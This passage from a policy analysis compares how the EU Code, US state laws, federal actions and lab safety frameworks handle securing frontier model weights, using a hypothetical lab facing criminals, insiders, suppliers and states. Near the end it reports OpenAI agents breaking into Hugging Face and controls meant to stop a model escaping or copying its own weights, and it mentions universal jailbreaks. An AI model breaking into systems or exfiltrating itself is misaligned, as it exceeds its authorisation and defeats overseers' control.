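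This pressure is stronger the more a company needs the government's business. A developer with no federal customers, such as the invented drug company Quillon, has no contract to lose. An agency that relies on one supplier also has less leverage, because it cannot easily cancel that supplier's contract. The memorandum helps by ordering agencies to buy from several vendors.

### Export controls on weights and on access

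Export law lets the government restrict companies even if they don't sell to it. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which brought model weights under export control for the first time. The framework covered closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the threshold California later chose for SB 53, and exempted published weights.

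The rule would have covered Northlake's main model, so Northlake would have needed a licence, or an exception from the requirement, to copy the weights to a data centre abroad. The control could not have prevented theft directly, because a foreign spy would ignore the licence requirement, but it could have stopped companies from storing weights in countries where theft was more likely.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the requirements would burden American companies, stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries.

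Thirteen months later, the same department used export law against a single company. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence research institute. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

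Anthropic suspended access for all customers, including Americans, because it could not easily comply otherwise. A company that sells a model over the internet usually knows its customers' card numbers and email addresses but not their citizenship. To keep part of its service running under a similar order, Northlake could find out which business customers can verify their users' nationality and build a way to suspend access for only the remaining customers.

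The directive restricted who could use the models but did not set rules for storing their weights. It could still affect weight security because it treated nationality as a sign of risk. An employer that removes every foreign employee's access may shut out a spy, but it also shuts out trusted engineers, perhaps including some who guard the weights. An American who has taken a bribe keeps access. Limiting what any one person can copy protects against both the spy and the bribed American, even when the employer does not know in advance who is dishonest.

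### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it did so at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes both events and argues that no single step creates a licensing regime, "but together they amount to one". In this view, a developer that saw Anthropic lose its customers overnight will not refuse a government request.

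Adam Conner repeated the charge in October. The framework had been finished for two months, but the White House still had not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covers, who can read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Northlake, which may also have to give the EU's AI Office information about the same model.

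Critics with different politics had already reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", Nolan reported in August. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the same case on 26 June, the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

Read strictly, the order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing does not rule this out, although it seems to. The disclaimer limits only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and Lutnick's letter relied on export controls. The Center for American Progress disagrees, calling the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. A developer that took the disclaimer as a promise that it could release a model whenever it liked would have been wrong ten days later.

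The courts might still limit the practice. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without authority under an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new act of Congress, and that judges would probably block an attempt quickly if it had neither. Such a ruling would protect a company that refused to take part and then sued, but it would do little for one that agreed to an informal request, because there may be no formal order for a judge to strike down.

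The critics' evidence also has a weakness, because the letter to Anthropic and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 both came in June, before the framework existed. They may have been improvised responses to unusually capable models, and officials may since have settled on a more predictable process. The administration also continued to use voluntary agreements. On 29 September it signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A better test would be how the government responds if a leading developer releases a covered model without review. If it does nothing, the scheme is voluntary in practice as well as in law.

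Until that happens, a company like Northlake should plan as though it cannot refuse the review. The terms for handling its weights therefore matter more, because it can't count on being able to reject poor security terms and still release its model. If refusal could cost it an export order, Northlake has to negotiate those terms early, before an approaching launch date weakens its bargaining position.

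### Whether securing the labs is a job for the state

One argument for a state duty is that RAND's two highest security levels address state-backed operations, and governments do not expect an ordinary company to defeat a foreign intelligence service alone. Another is that a theft would also harm people outside the company. Northlake would lose sales, but if the thief used the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protection. NSPM-11 partly reflects this reasoning in its offer of research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone".

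Opponents of a larger federal role point to its effect on innovation. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, concluded that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory in developing and selling competing models. This is a strong objection to closing a service without warning. GPT-5.6 is a milder case, since its broad launch was cleared 12 days after the preview began. Neither case is much evidence of how helping a company vet its staff or secure a data centre would affect innovation.

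Security slows research because researchers must work through restricted software and wait for a second person's approval. Government help would not remove these delays, and might make them worse if agencies brought the habits of classified work into a laboratory that depends on open discussion. Northlake could reduce the delays by applying the strictest rules only to the weights and the few machines that hold them.

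Smaller firms have different reasons for concern. Whether a state duty hurts them depends mostly on who pays and who is eligible. Suppose an isolated facility costs $45 million, an invented figure. That is less than 0.4% of Northlake's $12 billion revenue but half the revenue of an American start-up that earns $90 million. If the state required such facilities without paying for them, only large firms could afford to build frontier models. If it shared the cost, or let several small developers use one secure site, the start-up could have better protection than it could buy for itself.

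So far the arrangements favour the large firms. Officials went through the framework with only a handful of companies, and smaller and open-source labs told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published. Publication would do the government little harm and would remove one advantage the large firms have that is unrelated to security. It would not help open-weight developers much, since they give their weights away and don't need protection against theft after release.

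The most serious objection is that guarding a company's most valuable asset gives a government power over the company, because the government learns where the company is weak and can threaten to withdraw its help. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, but says the administration has used federal power against its opponents and is fighting Anthropic in court. The Center wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the bills before Congress, argues that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency".

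Federal help is valuable partly because the NSA and similar agencies have intelligence about foreign attackers, which a civilian agency would lack. But intelligence agencies could warn companies and help them defend themselves while a civilian body decided on model releases under published rules. The case for government help against theft by foreign states is strong, and it does not depend on giving the government control over which models reach the public.

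Under the present design, the NSA Director both decides which models are covered and is one of the officials who must form the security partnerships. When Northlake asks the NSA to look for weaknesses in its defences, it reveals them to the same agency that can call its next model in for review. Northlake may still decide to ask, because a foreign intelligence service that finds the weaknesses first will not tell it. Before asking, Northlake should obtain a written promise that the NSA will use the findings only for defence.

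## Setting and keeping a developer's own security pledges

California lets developers choose how well to protect their model weights, the EU Code leaves room for argument about which attackers a developer should expect, and US federal help is optional. Developers usually state their chosen level of protection in their safety frameworks, which they have revised often. One developer revised its framework eight days before a pledge in it first took effect.

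### From a test result to a security promise

Under a safety framework, a developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, compares the result with a threshold it set in advance, and applies the protection it has paired with that threshold. Few published thresholds contain numbers, but some in METR's template framework do. In that template, a model enters the tier for cyberattacks if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The developer must meet RAND's SL3 goal before it develops such a model.

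Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical American lab, gives its new model 100 of these challenges and the model solves 44. The score is below the threshold, but with 100 challenges the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the true rate could be 54%. Northlake's engineers may also have missed a prompt or software tool that would raise the score, and a thief with months to spare would look for one. A cautious company would treat the model as having reached the threshold and apply the stronger protection.

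The template's rule applies before development, so Northlake also has to forecast what the model will be able to do. METR suggests quick tests during training, including one each time "effective compute" doubles. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. If the model solves 20% of the challenges at one check and 35% at the next, Northlake should have SL3 protection ready before the following check.

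Real frameworks allow for the same uncertainty without giving figures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has the company start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical ones, to warn staff that a model may cross a critical threshold before the next full assessment.

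### How Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version in force in May 2025, was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic used the term AI Safety Level (ASL) for a set of safeguards that a model needed once it became dangerous enough. One threshold for requiring the ASL-3 security standard was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

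The standard covered attacks by criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and most employees, as well as state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It did not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by the few private groups with state-level resources.

Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy lists the ASL-3 controls it was planning in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights. An engineer who needed it could get temporary access by giving a reason, confirming the request on a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. Staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also planned to sweep its premises for listening devices and to plant fake model weights that would set off an alarm if an intruder opened them. It described these plans as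 non-binding. The standard committed Anthropic to a level of protection but let it change the methods.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 for it. The company had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. According to its activation announcement, it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. It had also begun to limit how much data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

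On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that its weapons scenario involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the model's refusals for everyone, than from theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk.

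This reasoning is weaker than it looks. An employee who publishes the weights also gives many people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic cannot recall a published file, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. The employees it excluded are also the ones it is most important for insider controls to stop. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak was more likely, but that would justify spending more on preventing jailbreaks, not necessarily less on protecting against insiders.

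Readers may also confuse ASL-3 with RAND's SL3 because the names are similar. SL3 and the EU Code's minimum both cover insiders. Anthropic signed the Code, so its confidential commitments to the AI Office should cover employees whom its public standard left out.

### What the leading frameworks promised in 2026

Anthropic and Google DeepMind issued new versions of their frameworks in 2026. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), on 28 May.

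| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | OpenAI, both documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Help with chemical or biological weapons; possible sabotage by AI; automated research | Help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation; faster or automated AI research | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement |
| Attackers named | From small teams to top-tier states | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, at the lowest level | Insiders; no class of outside attacker |
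| RAND level | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | SL2 with additions, SL3 or SL4, by capability | None |
| Outside checks | Yearly review of procedure; expert review of some risk reports | No outside security review promised | Security audits and certification; other tests at OpenAI's discretion |
| Room for weaker security | Anthropic does not promise SL4 on its own | Security that matches rivals' may be enough | A rival's weaker safeguards, under three conditions |

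**Google DeepMind** ties security most directly to RAND's scale. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could seriously help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. This level is SL2 plus background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team, simulated attacks and other measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind recommends SL3 if AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical pace, and SL4 for a model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at about the same cost as the team.

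Google DeepMind gives a reason for each level. For weapons, it argues that the groups who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. That assumes the thief is also the user, but a skilled gang could steal the weights and publish or sell them. For hacking, the company accepts that a strong model "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It still recommends only level 2+, because defenders could use AI too and stronger security would slow innovation. Google has signed the EU Code, and after publishing that admission it would find it hard to tell the AI Office that it expects no interest from states.

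**Anthropic** now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help a well-resourced team create new biological weapons, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to use protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply them to more kinds of use.

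Anthropic recommends similar security once AI automates research. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

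In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second test depends on the actual pace of progress. A model would not meet it if AI tools were doing most of the work but the pace stayed level because other sources of improvement were running out. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might then continue. This is a doubtful threshold for weight security, because a thief with plenty of computing power would gain an equally strong research tool whether or not Anthropic's own progress was speeding up.

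OpenAI gives more detail about controls than about attackers. In its governance framework, it promises encryption, approval by several people, limits on the rate of access and screening of staff. The list's headings closely follow Appendix 4 of the EU Code. OpenAI is also certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and has outside auditors examine its controls. Auditors can confirm that these controls exist, but OpenAI does not publish a target, such as SL3, against which to judge whether they are strong enough. The framework sorts models into three risk tiers but lists the same security measures for all three.

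OpenAI's Preparedness Framework links security to capability. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI outlined additional security controls. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified its response to the higher Critical threshold. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as planned.

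**Microsoft, xAI and Meta** set out their positions in 2025. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 calls for high-risk models to be protected against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is roughly the third of RAND's security levels. Microsoft also pledged to pause development if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 said the company's security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information.

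Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 did not specify which attackers its security measures were meant to stop. For models at its most dangerous level, Meta pledged to stop development and to prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. This allowed Meta to limit protection because of cost, even for the models that most needed it. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model might not reach it if a rival's model had the same ability. The binding frameworks that these three companies each publish under SB 53 are now the right starting point for judging them.

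### When a rival's weak security lowers the standard

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both allow themselves to protect a model less if competitors do. OpenAI's clause is stricter. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it announces the change, and if it stays "more protective than the other AI developer". The clause refers to safeguards in general, a term OpenAI elsewhere also uses for security controls.

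Google DeepMind may accept a lower level than it recommends if its measures "match or exceed" the security of other models with similar capabilities, and it does not promise to announce doing so. If Northlake had pledged SL3 and its closest rival had only SL2, a clause like Google's would let Northlake drop to SL2 without announcing it. Under OpenAI's wording, Northlake would have to stay above SL2 and explain itself publicly.

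The argument for such clauses is that a thief who can easily steal one model has little reason to attack a better-guarded equivalent. The EU Code uses similar reasoning to exempt a model that is inferior to one anybody can download. But a poorly guarded model has not necessarily leaked, and each additional one gives thieves another chance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model at SL2 has a 20% chance of being stolen in a year, a model at SL3 has a 5% chance, and the thefts are independent. With the rival at SL2 and Northlake at SL3, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 24%. If Northlake drops to SL2, the chance rises to 36%, so its extra protection still matters a lot even when a rival's security is weak.

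A company also has to know how well its rivals guard their weights, and they keep most of that secret. OpenAI's clause requires rigorous confirmation, so this secrecy should make it hard to use. Google's clause has no such requirement.

Anthropic's clauses on competitors mostly work in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a model that crosses its research threshold, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost that lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay its own work until it does. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic says it rewrote its policy to prepare for.

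### From the White House and Seoul to state law

The phrase "unreleased model weights" in SB 53 goes back at least to July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies agreed to treat the weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it and run a programme to detect insider threats. More companies joined later. The commitments had no thresholds, so they applied equally to all models, regardless of whether a model could help build a weapon.

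In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They repeated the promise about unreleased weights and agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, which explains why Meta and Microsoft published theirs that month. Each framework had to define when a risk would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point. CSET has since warned that competition may pressure a company to release a model that crosses its threshold if rivals are about to release similar ones.

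California's legislators turned the 2023 White House promise into a duty to describe protections against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The clause covers insiders, as the White House text does, and adds tampering to theft. The EU Code likewise has a section on "unreleased" parameters and another on insiders. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

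This history also helps with the dispute over whether SB 53 covers models already on sale. According to the White House fact sheet, the companies agreed that they should release model weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. In July 2023 OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-4 over the internet without releasing its weights. If California's drafters used "unreleased" in the same sense, weights stay unreleased until the developer distributes them, however many customers use the model. A court would not have to follow the earlier usage, but it is better evidence than law firms' summaries of the clause.

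### How far outside reviewers could check the pledges

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the sixteen safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models. They collected relevant passages for each measure and, for most of the measures, found passages from at least five companies.

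The result weakens the complaint that the drafters invented duties foreign to the industry. But the headline figure covers all sixteen commitments, most of which don't concern security, so it does not show how many companies aimed at SL3, as the draft's security commitment required. A passage may also be relevant to a measure but fall well short of meeting it. OpenAI's statement that it rate-limits access to parameters is relevant to a rule on how much data can leave, but it doesn't show whether the limit would stop someone from stealing the parameters slowly.

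Stelling and colleagues said their report did not indicate legal compliance and took no position on what companies should do. They relied on what companies had written, so a well-protected company with brief documents would look worse than a weakly protected one with detailed documents. They published on 11 July 2025, one day after the final Code replaced the draft they had used and dropped the draft's SL3 requirement. Their mapping therefore records what companies were saying publicly before the duties began.

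Later reviews looked at single companies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the Frontier Risk blog, welcomed level 2+ as an improvement but called the new section on governance thin. It concluded that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. That description fits, because Google's own staff decide both whether a model has reached a critical level and whether weaker security is adequate.

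Anthropic's policy provides for more outside scrutiny, although little of it concerns security directly. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures. Anthropic must also have an outside expert review a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish criticism. But the policy asks for reviewers who are experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, and they may not be able to tell whether a data centre could withstand an attack by an intelligence service.

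Self-reporting has revealed some failures. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few outsiders would have discovered them, because the evidence was inside the company.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would work alongside its own teams, using its models to look for weaknesses in its systems. This should find flaws that a document review would miss. However, OpenAI chose the firm, and the exercise does not measure its defences against a published target.

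### Whether developers rewrite pledges when they bind

Critics of voluntary frameworks argue that companies keep their pledges only while doing so requires little sacrifice. The record of changes that affect weight security is mixed.

| Date | Change | Effect on the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic drops its promise to protect models at its lower level, ASL-2, against distillation | Weaker |
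| February 2025 | Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability | Clearer |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes its strictest standards recommendations to the industry | Weaker, with more reporting |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind raises its lowest recommendation to level 2+ | Stronger |
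| August 2026 | OpenAI tightens security for research on its most capable models | Stronger |

Anthropic's amendment of May 2025 is the critics' clearest example, because the company changed its ASL-3 standard only when it was about to have to meet it. Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 since at least the previous October, and nothing in its explanation for the change depended on a discovery made in May. If jailbreaks were a likelier route to disaster than a dishonest engineer, that was already true when the company wrote the standard.

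The February 2026 rewrite went further. GovAI recounts that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version has no such unconditional promise. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic reported that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could fully automate entry-level AI research, a threshold that brought extra duties under the old policy. Anthropic had concluded that its newest model did not cross the threshold, so those duties did not yet apply, though the company could foresee them.

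Anthropic argues in its defence that a pause by one company can make the world less safe. It says that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Since 2026 Anthropic has published regular reports on its risks and a roadmap of security goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", though it must disclose when it misses one. The goals include what it calls moonshot projects, launched by April 2026, which explore unconventional ways to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers.

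Developers also have a practical reason not to promise SL4. CSET judged that even developing the option to secure some weights against state-level attackers could take years, because it is hard to protect a model that many untrusted people are using. A company that had promised to reach SL4 by the time its models had a certain capability might develop the capability first. It would then have to stop, break the promise or rewrite it, and investors and staff would press for a rewrite.

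However, this supports making an honest promise, not the particular one Anthropic now makes. Anthropic could have kept a firm commitment to some level between ASL-3 and SL4, or promised to reach SL4 by a fixed date. The argument about competitors also applies better to a pause than to security. A company that pauses falls behind, but one that guards its weights better mainly spends more and works somewhat more slowly, and it protects its lead from theft.

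Some changes strengthened pledges. Google's level 2+ covers insiders, which RAND's SL2 does not. The change also brought Google's recommendation for dangerous models close to the EU Code's minimum set of attackers to defend against. Google had signed the Code the year before, and this may have prompted the change, although Google does not say so.

OpenAI's measures of August 2026 show that the company does not always abandon safeguards that slow its work. It paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It moved work on Astra to more isolated systems and left a significant number of tasks stopped until they met the new standard. The added monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

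These steps are weaker evidence that the framework itself works. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI cites that incident alongside the finding about Astra. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have done less in response to the finding. Most of the measures also aim to stop a model from escaping or attacking other systems. They would make it harder for a model to copy its own weights, but a foreign intelligence service attacking from outside would face only some of them.

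The charge is therefore too broad, but it describes the most demanding pledges well. Developers have kept or raised their protection against criminals and, in Google's case, insiders, but they have been far less willing to promise protection against states. Google recommends SL4 only if the whole field adopts it, Anthropic has made it a recommendation to others as well as itself, and OpenAI names no level. Whether a company believes it can meet a pledge without falling behind seems to matter more than what the pledge costs.

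A company like Northlake could use a notice period to guard against the temptation to weaken its own security pledges. It might promise that any weakening will take effect 90 days after publication and will never apply to a model already in training. Anthropic publishes changes on or before the day they take effect, and OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days afterwards, so neither gives outsiders time to object. The notice period would occasionally force Northlake to follow a mistaken rule for three months. But if Anthropic had been bound by such a clause in May 2025, it would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under its original insider rule or delay the release.

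## Testing the regimes against the same attacks

Northlake, the invented American lab, has finished training a successor to its main model and plans to start selling it in three months. It keeps the weights, a 4-terabyte file, in a rented data centre. Northlake has signed the EU Code and must meet the full requirements of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which this comparison treats as already in force. In a pledge similar to those of the leading labs, it promises to stop attacks by criminal groups and most dishonest employees and to increase protection as its models become more capable, but it makes no firm promise about attacks by national governments.

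Five attackers want Northlake's model. A criminal group has bought an engineer's password, and an employee with legitimate access hopes to sell a copy. Someone has taken control of a supplier whose software runs on Northlake's servers. A foreign intelligence service also wants the model, and a rival plans to copy its abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions.

| Attack | EU Code | State laws | Federal guidance | Typical pledge |
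|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals with a stolen password | Requires protection and lists measures | Require a description of practices against "external parties" | Advises strict limits on access | Promises protection |
| Dishonest employee | Requires protection and lists measures | Require a description of practices against internal parties | Advises two-person rules | Promises protection, sometimes with exceptions |
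| Compromised supplier | Lists no measure for vetting suppliers | Do not mention suppliers | Gives detailed advice | Covers suppliers only as a route for a named attacker |
| State intelligence service | Requires protection if the company expects the attack | Do not mention states | Offers help but sets no standard | Makes no firm promise |
| Rival sending mass queries | Unclear | Leave it open | Recommends countermeasures | No common promise |

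### Stolen passwords and dishonest employees

All four sets of rules point to much the same defences against the criminals. Multi-factor authentication should stop them if they have only a password. If they do get in, they should be able to reach few machines and take little data through the engineer's account. But the experts RAND consulted for its 2026 study of algorithmic insights thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials, because such attacks succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes.

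If Northlake forgets to turn on multi-factor authentication for one old server that can reach the weights, it departs from a measure listed in the Code without an alternative that achieves the same objective. In California, it breaks the law only if its published framework promised this control or something that depends on it. Ignoring the federal advice carries no penalty in itself. The company's pledge to stop criminal groups does not mention particular servers, so outsiders would struggle to show that the lapse broke the pledge.

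The employee is harder to stop because they already have a working password and a reason to use it. The most direct obstacle would be two-person approval, which prevents anyone from copying the weights alone, but it isn't listed in Appendix 4 of the Code, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute. The appendix relies on measures such as limits on output and background checks, which extend to contractors. The federal agencies' 2024 advice includes two-person approval, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe it among their own controls. The Code may still require it in effect, since Northlake must show that its protections meet a Security Goal that covers insiders, but a security team that only followed the Appendix 4 list would miss it.

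### A compromised supplier

A frontier developer depends on software from many outside companies and volunteers. If Northlake has 40 suppliers and each has a 1% chance of a serious compromise in a given year (both figures are invented), there is about a 33% chance that at least one is compromised. RAND's experts rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for attackers of every class, because most AI development rests on open-source software that is easy to exploit. They thought tampering with hardware would be much harder for amateurs.

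The Code's list could even help this attacker. It includes regular software updates, which close known security holes, but a compromised supplier can hide malicious code in an update. A company that installs every update immediately will install that one too. RAND suggests auditing outside software and staying on the same version until the company decides to change it. Northlake would have to balance this against the risk of running old software with known flaws.

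The Code's definition of the minimum outside attacker leaves another gap, because it covers only groups with "no pre-existing access to the target organisation". Criminals who break into a supplier in order to rob Northlake fit that definition. But if they had already controlled the supplier for a year before noticing that Northlake was a customer, they arguably had pre-existing access and fall outside the definition. Northlake would be unwise to rely on this reading, because its Security Goal must also cover other attackers it expects.

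The Code does set a security condition for one group of outsiders, the independent evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. They must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols in place". The condition makes sense because they may work with the version of the model that has the fewest safeguards. Northlake could put a similar condition in its contracts with suppliers. The federal supply chain sheet of March 2026 would help Northlake write one, since it fits this attack better than any of the binding rules.

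### An intelligence service

The Code requires developers to defend against, at minimum, an outside team of ten with €1 million, but a state attacker can be much stronger. RAND compares a standard operation by a leading state-sponsored group to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. It compares a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states to 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion.

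The leading labs do not seem ready for either. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing both below the third level.

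The small difference between these accounts matters because a lab at the third level could probably stop the criminals and the dishonest employee, while a lab below it might not. Both companies have signed the Code, which at minimum requires protection against roughly the same attackers as the third level. A rating just below that level would not prove a breach, since the Code doesn't specify how likely the protections must be to work, but the company would have to explain its protections to the AI Office.

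None of the binding rules would require Northlake to reach the fourth level before launch. The federal partnerships under NSPM-11 offer the most relevant help, but Northlake has to ask for it.

### Where the rules agree

**Limiting who can reach the weights** is the clearest point of agreement. The Code has companies approve each person and program by name, the federal agencies advise limiting the number of privileged users, and the leading labs promise similar restrictions. The state laws do not require such limits, but a developer could hardly describe its security credibly without them.

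All the regimes also include **insider safeguards**, but they differ on who counts as an insider. The Code's definition is broader than the one in Anthropic's May 2025 standard, so Northlake would meet both by designing for the Code's.

The rules agree less on **outside testing**. The Code requires independent security reviews only if a company lacks the expertise itself, but the company must normally include any such reviews in its Model Report. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to check their safeguards. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual audit, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls a first in the United States. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after 2027 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

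These checks find different faults. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor would therefore have little reason to look for the forgotten server unless Northlake's framework had promised multi-factor authentication on it. Hired hackers trying to steal the weights would look for it anyway, so Northlake needs both kinds of test.

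**Protection rises with capability** under the Code, the state laws and the developers' pledges, which all call for developers to define thresholds and link safeguards to them. The federal advice of 2024 treats all weights alike, so Northlake can't use it to decide when a model needs more protection.

Much of this agreement is among Western companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares developers' policies with the Code's commitments and lists published frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

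### Where the rules differ

The differences in form between the rules matter most when attackers learn something new. Suppose criminals discover a way round the hardware keys that Northlake's engineers use to log in. Under the Code, Northlake must respond, because its protections no longer meet its Security Goal. Its own pledge to stop criminals also requires it to respond. Northlake still follows the federal advice, because that advice is a list and Northlake has everything on it. In California, Northlake complies as long as it keeps using the keys in the way its framework describes.

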